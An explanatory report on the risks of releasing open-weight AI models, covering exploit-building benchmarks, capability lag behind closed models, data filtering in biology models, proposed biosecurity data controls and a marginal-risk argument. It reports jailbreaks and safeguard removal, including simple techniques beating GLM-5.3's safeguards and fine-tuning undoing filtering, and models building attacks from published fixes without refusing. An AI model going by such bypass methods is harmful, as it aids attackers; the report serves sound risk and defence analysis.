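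CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw in a program's source code and confirm it by triggering an error. In ExploitBench, the model is given information about a flaw and must turn it into a working attack. The flaws are 41 from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Models earn points for partial progress, from making V8 crash to running any code they choose. A model could therefore do very well on CyberGym by making programs crash, but it would need further skills to take control of them.

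GLM-5.3's training is another likely reason for the difference. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, which is close to what CyberGym measures. The top three models were less than one percentage point apart on that test, so GLM-5.3's first place means little. For an attacker who already knows about a flaw, ExploitBench is the more relevant test, and GLM-5.3 was far behind on it.

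Its ExploitBench score was still more than double the 24.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.2. It was also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, a closed model from April. This suggests a lag of about four months, though the comparison is rough because different organisations ran the tests.

Z.ai achieved this improvement entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another organisation with enough chips, expertise and practice tasks might have been able to do the same. OpenAI's extra hacking training had barely helped gpt-oss a year earlier, but given Z.ai's improvement, developers cannot assume that a published model will stay at the level they measured, because a well-resourced adversary could make it considerably better at hacking.

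### The lag in December 2026

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the largest of that summer's leading open-weight models, but it did not match the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the best closed models at building attacks and at attacking "The Last Ones". The Decoder reported that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

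TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. In AISI's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. An adversary who can make repeated attempts may need only one success, but on a real network each failure gives defenders a chance to notice the attack.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models had similar results on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 had come out in June, about four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro and five months before its weights were published. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though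 Moonshot had deliberately limited its hacking skills during training.

Even if open-weight models stay the same distance behind closed ones, adversaries keep getting better models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in long attacks that AISI had ever measured, and in July AISI did not know whether open-weight models would match them. By November, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5, which was newer than both.

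However, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of the new networks, and AISI notes that Anthropic already had a more capable model by then. The match between the two models covers only cyberattacks, so it does not show how far open-weight models trail in biology or other dangerous fields.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it. Kimi refused nothing, and a successful attack cost about $42, which an individual could afford.

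## Datasets that may be too dangerous to publish

An adversary who wants to make an open-weight model more dangerous needs data to train it on. For some skills, this data may be harder to get than the model or the computers. Some researchers therefore argue that a few kinds of dataset should stay private, even if the model weights are public.

### Harm from accurate data

A hazardous dataset can work well for the people who train models on it but harm others, whereas poisoned data harms the people who train on it. A hazardous dataset may also be accurate, in which case checking its hash or signature only confirms that the dangerous file arrived intact.

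Some data is hazardous because of what a model can learn from it. Vaccine designers benefit from measurements of how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread, but a model trained on those measurements might also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

Other datasets expose the people they describe. A genome can identify its donor even without a name, because anyone with a sample of the donor's DNA can look for a match. Donors cannot change their genes after a leak, as they could a stolen password. A model trained on patient records may also memorise some of them, so publishing its weights can expose patients too.

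Publishing the answers to a safety test can make the test useless. A model trained on them might refuse every dangerous request in the test but comply with similar requests elsewhere, and evaluators would then trust a misleading score. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which five test-related datasets were opened, suggests that models can search for such data themselves. Evaluators can write new questions after a leak, but nobody can make a published genome or virus dataset private again.

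### Models trained without dangerous biology

The filtering experiment mentioned earlier shows how much a model's dangerous knowledge depends on its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model got the full dataset, and the others got versions without text on dangerous biology.

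The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which covered about 92% of the documents in the main stage of training.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those that looked dangerous.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had flagged. This was crude, because the second stage would have cleared nearly half of the flagged documents in the last portion of the training data.

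The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons, not on whether they could help make one. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version that never showed the model the options together, and on this version the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge.

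The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtering remained effective for all 10,000 training steps, while the best safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics.

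Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect suitable data to be the bigger obstacle. The text they used came from an earlier project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and researchers have to register to download the text. Collecting more dangerous material might take more expertise, though nobody knows how much of that material an adversary would need.

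Filtering creates its own problem, because the rejected documents are a ready-made collection of the text an adversary would want. The team did not release its filtered data.

### When the user supplies the information

Filtering did not stop the models from using a paper they were given. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that an AI model had written from summaries of biology papers, and they included the relevant summary in each prompt.

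Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, so filtering and circuit breaking work well together. But no combination of methods withstood an adversary who both retrained the model and gave it the summary. Training models on false biology brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply for a single paper and a simple question, but it is less convincing for an agent that can search for hundreds of papers and explain them to a novice. The experiment also used small models and tested only their factual knowledge, so it is much better evidence about what filtered models know than about what a determined person could do with them.

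### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts and generates DNA much as a language model handles text. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, developed it with Nvidia and several universities. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA.

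The training data for Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to generate proteins from dangerous viruses with the model, the results were "effectively random". A narrow exclusion like this can still leave a model very useful. The developers kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which could help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, and 16 of 285 bacterial viruses designed with Evo 2 worked in laboratory tests.

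Outside researchers have since tested how easily the exclusion can be undone. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a little further training restored some of the missing ability, and that the model's internal activity contained traces of it even before that training. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe another test in which retraining improved Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. But the recovered ability was weak. Wei and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 (1 would be perfect) between the model's predictions and the measured effects of mutations, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse.

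In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader study of protein models, which learn from the building blocks of proteins instead of DNA. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect people, but stayed about as good at predicting other proteins. Strict filtering worked better on larger models. However, retraining on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AISI, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release weights,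 and this result undermines that reason.

The language models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attack that cost about as much, possibly because filtering left a larger gap in their knowledge. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effects of filtering last longer when it removes a whole field of science than when it removes a niche topic. A protein model trained without viral data still learns how proteins work in general, so it may have little left to learn about viruses.

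In both cases, the adversary needed data that the developer had removed. Filtering offers little protection if anyone can download that data for free, but much more if it is hard to obtain. A state might have its own supply, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model might gain from private or state-controlled datasets.

### Five levels for biological data

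Developers currently decide for themselves which biological data to leave out. Euronews (2026) reported that Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, complained that developers have no expert-backed guidance and have to make their best guess. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed controls |
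|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, activity logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Accredited users, physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace leaks |
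| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval for each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening before access, plus stricter identity checks and records |

The names resemble laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. Some of the controls come from computer security. For example, a host could plant realistic-looking but biologically impossible records that no legitimate project would need, and investigate anyone who opened them.

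The scheme would cover only newly created data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, nobody can recall data from the open web. The lower levels are much less useful as a result, since an adversary can still get already published virus sequences. The scheme could be more useful at the top levels, where the data comes from expensive new experiments.

More than 100 researchers had called for controls on hazardous data in general, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) describes its specific restrictions as an expansion of that call. Axios overstated their support for the details when it reported that they had endorsed the framework.

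Another proposal, *BioTIER* (2026), sorts biological content by how AI models should handle it. It recommends removing the most hazardous category from training data and having models refuse almost everyone's questions about it. Verified scientists whose institutions supervise them could get answers on a second category, and everything else would stay unrestricted. *BioTIER* acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically set up this kind of user verification for AI biosecurity.

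### Who would hold the data

Most controlled-access repositories let approved researchers download files. The host can check who they are and what they plan to do, but after the download it has to trust them, their colleagues and their computers. For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to work in trusted research environments, where the data never leaves the host. A project would run roughly as follows:

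1. The host verifies the researcher's identity, and the researcher's institution signs an agreement that limits what the project may do.
2. The researcher sends a program to an isolated computer that holds the data.
3. The program analyses the data or trains a model there, while the host records what it does.
4. The host checks the results before releasing them. It does not release the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data.

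OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers in England analyse health records, already works in a similar way. These environments have not yet handled large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

This arrangement protects against careless or dishonest users but requires more trust in the host. A single break-in could expose the most dangerous data from many laboratories. The host must also run programs written by outsiders, so it needs to isolate each project to avoid a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Encrypted processing could in principle hide the data from the host's staff, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that keeping data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible.

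Under the proposal, the US Congress would pay for a shared environment that small laboratories could use, and would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification by a fixed deadline. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. The proposal calls for an independent board rather than the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, because a funder may not be objective about the risks of work it pays for.

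### What the levels could cost science

Access controls could delay research at the start of an epidemic, when speed matters most and laboratories around the world need the same data at once. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection to the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, though it praises the proposal overall. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, but scientists have to recognise the outbreak first, and open data helps them do that. Keeping data on unfamiliar viruses open until a committee had reviewed it would avoid the delay, but it would mean publishing some data that nobody could later withdraw.

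Under existing controls, NIH committees can take months to review requests for human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at disfavoured research, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The proposal's fixed deadlines and independent appeals would address these complaints, but only if the committees had enough expert staff.

The levels may also be wrong to treat laboratory measurements of what a virus does as more hazardous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce. If this approach keeps improving, the strictest controls will protect data that an adversary does not need. Restricting sequences more tightly would address this, but it would affect far more scientists.

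Controls in one country also do little if laboratories elsewhere publish similar data, so the proposal depends in the long run on every country with significant biological research adopting similar rules. The US government has reasons to want more data in circulation, since its Genesis Mission aims to train AI on huge scientific datasets. Open data is popular with researchers too. People had downloaded Evo 2's training dataset more than 48,000 times by March 2026, according to Arc Institute.

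But stricter control of data could let developers share models more openly. They could publish the weights of a model trained on filtered data with less risk if an adversary could not get the data needed to restore the missing ability. The restrictions would mostly burden a small group of scientists, while everyone who uses open-weight biology models would benefit.

### The 2025 US rules on health and genetic data

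The United States already restricts foreign access to some data about people. Two sets of rules that took effect in April 2025 apply to the same "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

The NIH barred institutions in China and some other countries from its controlled-access repositories, including dbGaP, a large collection of genetic and health data. The ban depends on where the institution is, so an American working at a university in Beijing loses access, while a Chinese citizen at a British university can still apply. This makes sense if the main worry is that a government could force an institution to hand over the data. The host has to check the applicant's institution as well as the project's purpose, but it cannot easily tell whether an approved researcher later shares a copy.

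The Justice Department's rule covers companies and other private holders of data. It applies to genetic data on more than 100 Americans or health data on more than 10,000, even if the holder has removed the names or encrypted the files. It bars the sale of such data to companies based in or at least half owned by the listed countries, and to foreigners who mainly live there. An American company can still give these parties access to health data through some arrangements, such as hiring a supplier or an employee, if it follows set security measures. The rule mostly prohibits sharing large amounts of human genetic data with them.

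An American host therefore has to know what data it holds, how many people the data describes, and who owns and controls the organisation asking for it. When it sells data to a buyer in any other foreign country, the contract must forbid resale to the listed countries. The rule exempts research under a federal grant or contract, so it mainly affects companies and privately funded scientists.

Excluding whole countries also excludes people with no connection to spying. A children's hospital in Shanghai that studies a rare cancer can no longer request American patients' data from the NIH to check its findings, and American patients may miss out on what it would have learned. This harm is hard to measure because studies that never begin leave no record. The security benefit is hard to measure too, since a hostile state could still steal the data or obtain it through a researcher elsewhere.

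Neither set of rules was designed for the virus data that worries Bloomfield and colleagues. The Justice Department's rule also exempts personal data that is lawfully available in open repositories, which anyone can download, including buyers in listed countries.

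## Is release an unacceptable risk? The argument premise by premise

Some safety researchers think developers should keep the weights of their most capable models private. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The argument for this view has five premises:

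1. The model gives real help to people who want to cause severe harm.
2. Adversaries would not have that help without the release.
3. The developer cannot undo the release.
4. Defenders cannot adapt in time.
5. The added harm outweighs the benefits.

Most of these premises are matters of degree. A model can help attackers a little or a lot, and a browser company may adapt in time while a hospital does not. If any of the first four premises is only partly true, the added harm is smaller, so the argument can fail even if no premise is completely false. The argument also applies only to the most capable models, because most of the three million models on Hugging Face would be of little use to an attacker.

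### Real help with severe harm

The evidence for this premise is strongest for cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that Z.ai's open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress this difference. But SaferAI, which sells no rival model, found that the older GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was given.

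One objection is that a working attack is only part of a crime. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that someone attacking the Firefox browser still has to set up a malicious website, and a victim has to visit it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, add that attackers must also find targets and avoid detection, but they point out that building the attack used to be the hardest step because few people had the skills. A criminal group that already knows how to choose victims and collect ransoms would therefore gain more from the model than a beginner would.

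The premise holds for hacking, but these tests measure only what a model can do. They don't measure the resulting damage, which for the same attack might range from exposing one person's photos to closing a hospital.

### Marginal risk

An adversary who already has a similar tool gains little from a new one. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore focus on marginal risk. They define it as the extra danger to society from deliberate misuse of open models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They describe it only in words, but one way to write it is

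marginal risk = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × Hᵢ

Here i is a kind of attacker, pᵢ is the chance that attackers of that kind cause a given harm if the developer publishes the weights, qᵢ is the same chance if it does not, and Hᵢ is the size of the harm. Σ means adding up the results for every kind of attacker.

All the numbers in this example are invented. They give the chance of one major attack in a year.

| Kind of attacker | Chance without release | Chance with release | Harm | Added harm per year |
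|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | 30% | 32% | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Criminal groups | 10% | 20% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Lone individuals | 1% | 6% | $500 million | $25 million |

The total is $425 million a year. Hostile states are the most dangerous attackers, but the release hardly changes what they can do. Criminal groups add just as much harm because the release doubles their chance of success. A row could also be negative, for example if hospitals used the published model to fix security flaws, making attacks on them less likely to succeed.

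If a rival has already published a model that is almost as good, the three chances without the developer's release rise to 31.5%, 18% and 5%. The release then adds only $50 million, $40 million and $5 million, or $95 million in all. The existence of such a rival model is the strongest objection to the premise that adversaries would otherwise lack the help.

But the total harm has not changed. The rival's release accounts for $330 million of it and the developer's for $95 million. If two similar developers each expect the other to publish, each may count only $95 million against its own release, which would leave $235 million of the harm uncounted.

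"Someone else will publish it anyway" is a good argument only if someone else will do so soon. If the rival is still six months away from publishing, the developer's release adds harm at the full rate for those six months, or about $213 million, and at the lower rate afterwards.

### What adversaries already had

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some of this out.

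Their own preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws. They knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one, and defenders could use the same tools. But they found a considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because image models could run on a phone and users could easily remove the safeguards.

The conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024. By late 2026 open-weight models could build whole attacks, so a low estimate from 2024 is weak evidence about a model such as GLM-5.3.

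Attackers can also use closed models. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on many kinds of request. Criminals also buy illicit access to closed models through resellers. These options reduce the marginal risk of publishing weights, but they are less reliable than published weights because the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak or shut down an account.

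The premise is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability. It is much weaker for the second or third if attackers can easily get and run the earlier ones.

### Release cannot be undone

Hardly anyone disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. The recent case of Artex, a hacking program rather than a model, shows how little withdrawal can achieve. Artex, which a Chinese security engineer published in August 2026, can use any language model to carry out several stages of a cyberattack automatically. The engineer removed it after criminals began using it, but the FBI said that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition were still spreading (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still offering it to anyone (*‘The Code Is Already Copied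 Everywhere’*).

A better objection is that a permanent release does not necessarily cause permanent harm. An old hacking model becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. This protects phones and browsers well because they update themselves, but an old model could remain dangerous for years to medical devices and factory controls, which Xiao and colleagues describe as slow or difficult to update.

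Publication cannot be undone, so waiting is worthwhile if the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision, such as whether a rival's model has led to more attacks.

### Capability lag and repair time

Whether defenders can adapt depends on the capability lag and on repair time, which is how long defenders take to find a flaw, write a fix and get it onto people's machines. AISI estimated that the lag for hacking was about four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

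Some defenders used the lag well. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

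If the weights of Mythos Preview had been public from the start, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. Delaying publication is therefore valuable, but only if defenders have access to the model and use it.

The head start mainly helps with flaws that attackers have not yet found. It helps less with flaws that defenders have just fixed, because a published fix can show attackers exactly where to look.

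### Attacks built from published fixes

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. In that time, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, find what changed and work out how to attack anyone who still has the old one. This used to take experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix.

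Xiao and colleagues tested how much faster AI models could turn a published fix into an attack. They chose 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. The median fix had been public for 19 days before the corrected browser came out. The researchers gave each model the fix and copies of the software from before and after it, but no internet access. To pass, a model's attack had to read a secret file that the old version should have protected, and fail to read it on the new version.

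Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of the 18 fixes. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. The test used Firefox's engine on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences, so it did not show that the model could take over a user's computer.

The researchers also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which no source code was available. The model turned eight of them into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

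Mythos Preview was a closed model, but in October the research group Epoch AI ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, which anyone could download (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model had up to 48 hours and only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a web page read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

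The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including its experiments and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The team spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success.

Together, the two studies give a rough timetable:

| Event | Time |
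|---|---|
| Mythos Preview builds its first attack from a Firefox fix | Just under 1 hour |
| GLM-5.3 builds an attack on Firefox | 12 to 48 hours |
| A Windows update reaches 90% of devices in a managed fleet | About 7 days |
| Those devices have to restart to install it | Day 11 |
| Firefox fix goes from public code to users (median, early 2026) | 19 days |

Users are exposed for roughly the time the update takes minus the time the attack takes. If the update takes 19 days and the attack takes two, they are exposed for about 17 days. Firefox now updates weekly, so if every fix went out in the next update, it would wait at most seven days, and users would still be exposed for up to five.

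Mozilla could shorten this further by keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, as Ament and colleagues recommend. The researchers do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

The premise that defenders cannot adapt in time is therefore partly true. Large software companies can fix many flaws within the capability lag and shorten the patch gap. Small organisations and owners of old equipment often cannot do either, and publishing a model exposes them along with everyone else.

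Defenders will also have to keep adapting. In December 2026 two models completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open-weight models continue to lag by the same amount, they could reach that level around the middle of 2027.

### The benefits that only this release would bring

Supporters of open release point to benefits that closed models lack. Outside researchers can examine the weights and repeat one another's experiments. Companies can adapt a model to a rare language or a specialised job. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models can weaken a few large companies' control over what AI will and won't do, and reduce the risk that thousands of products fail together because they depend on the same model.

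Openness can also help with defence. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to analyse its own break-in. Papadatos calls the argument overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both have a point, since Hugging Face has engineers skilled enough to put the model to use within days, but most hospitals do not.

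Papadatos's objection would be weaker if companies with skilled staff defended everyone else, for instance by fixing software that hospitals also use, though the hospitals would still have to install the fixes.

A fair comparison counts only the benefits and harm that release would add to what would have happened anyway. Suppose that publishing the imaginary model Heron would bring $600 million of benefits a year, but weaker open-weight models already provide $450 million of that. Heron's release would add only $150 million, much less than the $425 million of added harm in the earlier example. A similar model from a rival would shrink both figures, but if Heron then added $95 million of harm and $30 million of benefits, publishing it would still be a bad decision.

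Supporters often mistakenly count all the benefits of open-weight AI in favour of a single release, and opponents often make the same mistake with the harms. Researchers and small companies get much of the value from models far less capable than the best one, and developers could continue to publish those. Giving the best model only to vetted defenders would provide some of the remaining benefits.

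The benefits are harder to measure than the harm because security warnings record harm, and there are no equivalent notices when a small company saves money or a scientist finishes a project early. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been survivable?

In early autumn 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He expected more cyberattacks, but thought the danger would grow faster rather than jump suddenly. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed.

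Lambert was answering people who had expected much worse. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had warned that as such abilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted that attackers would get previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that "It would be chaos." Lambert found Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two.

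Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". He still largely stood by his argument, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which companies would have to change how they maintain software. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

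The experience with GLM-5.3 is evidence against the most dramatic predictions. If a model of that level could quickly cripple the internet, some sign should have appeared within weeks. But GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April, for several reasons.

Most importantly, defenders fixed thousands of flaws in the four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. Attackers with Mythos in April would have found those flaws still open. GLM-5.3 may also have been weaker than Mythos Preview. On Barry's measure, it matched the best closed models from six to seven months before its release in August. Those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

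A month is also a short time for criminals to learn a new tool and for victims to discover and report break-ins. A better test began in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that model comparable to the newer Mythos 5.

Even if Lambert is right, such a release might still have been unacceptable. A country can survive a flood that damages ten thousand homes, but nobody would cause one without a very good reason. Wiblin's "disaster" and Lambert's "acceleration" could describe the same number of attacks, since neither said how many he meant.

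### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The rise looks like the harm opponents of open release predicted, and it began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

But Artex came out in August too, and the NCSC named it as the main program attracting attention. The NCSC also listed five similar programs and linked attackers' lower costs to these programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not estimate how many attackers used each kind of model.

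Artex works with any language model, so finding it on a victim's network does not show that the attacker used open weights. The developer of a closed model may be able to find the attacker's prompts in its records, but if the attacker ran a downloaded model, investigators would need to seize the attacker's machine or find logs left behind. Evidence of how much harm open weights cause is therefore especially hard to collect.

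Even a complete list of the models used in attacks would not show the marginal risk of releasing weights. Suppose attackers used open-weight models in 60 of 100 attacks, but in 45 of those cases they could have bought illicit access to a closed model instead. The open weights would then have added only 15 attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

The NCSC's other findings support both sides. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, their attacks were easy to detect, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. These facts count against the idea that AI has made defence impossible. But the programs made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and they could find a forgotten password or key within minutes. The FBI found that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours,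 and that people with little technical skill could carry out complex attacks.

Three weeks earlier, officials said that the number of newly discovered flaws was surging but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI to exploit old flaws more often without exploiting many of the new ones.

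Open weights probably contributed to the rise, since the NCSC names them and they are cheap and hard to monitor. The public evidence does not show that they caused most of it, or that attacks would have stayed at their earlier level without them.

### The same argument for biology

For biological weapons, the weakest premise is that the model gives real help. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Those studies are too old to establish what 2026 models can do. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model can describe but not supply.

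Adversaries may already have some of the help that a new model could give. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. A new open-weight model would therefore add risk mainly by being better at such tasks.

The premise about defenders is much stronger for biology than for hacking. Mozilla can fix a browser in days, but protecting a population against a new virus can take more than a year. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and vaccinating most of the population took many more months. That delay is longer than the capability lag for hacking, and nobody has a comparable estimate of the lag for biology.

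A head start also helps less against engineered viruses than against software flaws. Software companies can use a closed model to find flaws and fix them before attackers can exploit them, but scientists cannot prepare a vaccine for every virus someone might design. They can still improve general defences, such as early detection of outbreaks. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen their customers' orders, which Tse and colleagues list among the measures that make society more resilient.

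The possible harm is so large that a tiny change in probability could dominate the calculation. If a release raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 0.001 percentage points, it would add $100 million of expected harm a year, and an increase of 0.01 points would add $1 billion. No test can distinguish the two increases, because both are far too small to measure and such a pandemic may never have happened before.

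The case against release could therefore be stronger for biology than for hacking, even though there is weaker evidence that models actually help attackers in biology. Developers may avoid part of this problem by removing dangerous biology from the training data, at least when an adversary cannot easily get the missing data.

### Release to one hostile state

A single hostile state might steal the weights or force a data centre to hand them over. In the invented example, only the first row of the table would then apply, so the added harm falls from $425 million to $200 million. But the benefits almost disappear too, so a leak to one state can be worse overall than publication even though it does less damage.

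The other premises change too. A state can use the weights more fully than a lone individual can, but its gain depends on what it could build itself. A country whose own companies are close behind would gain a few months, while one with no AI industry could gain years. Defenders may also be slower to adapt, because a secret theft gives them no warning.

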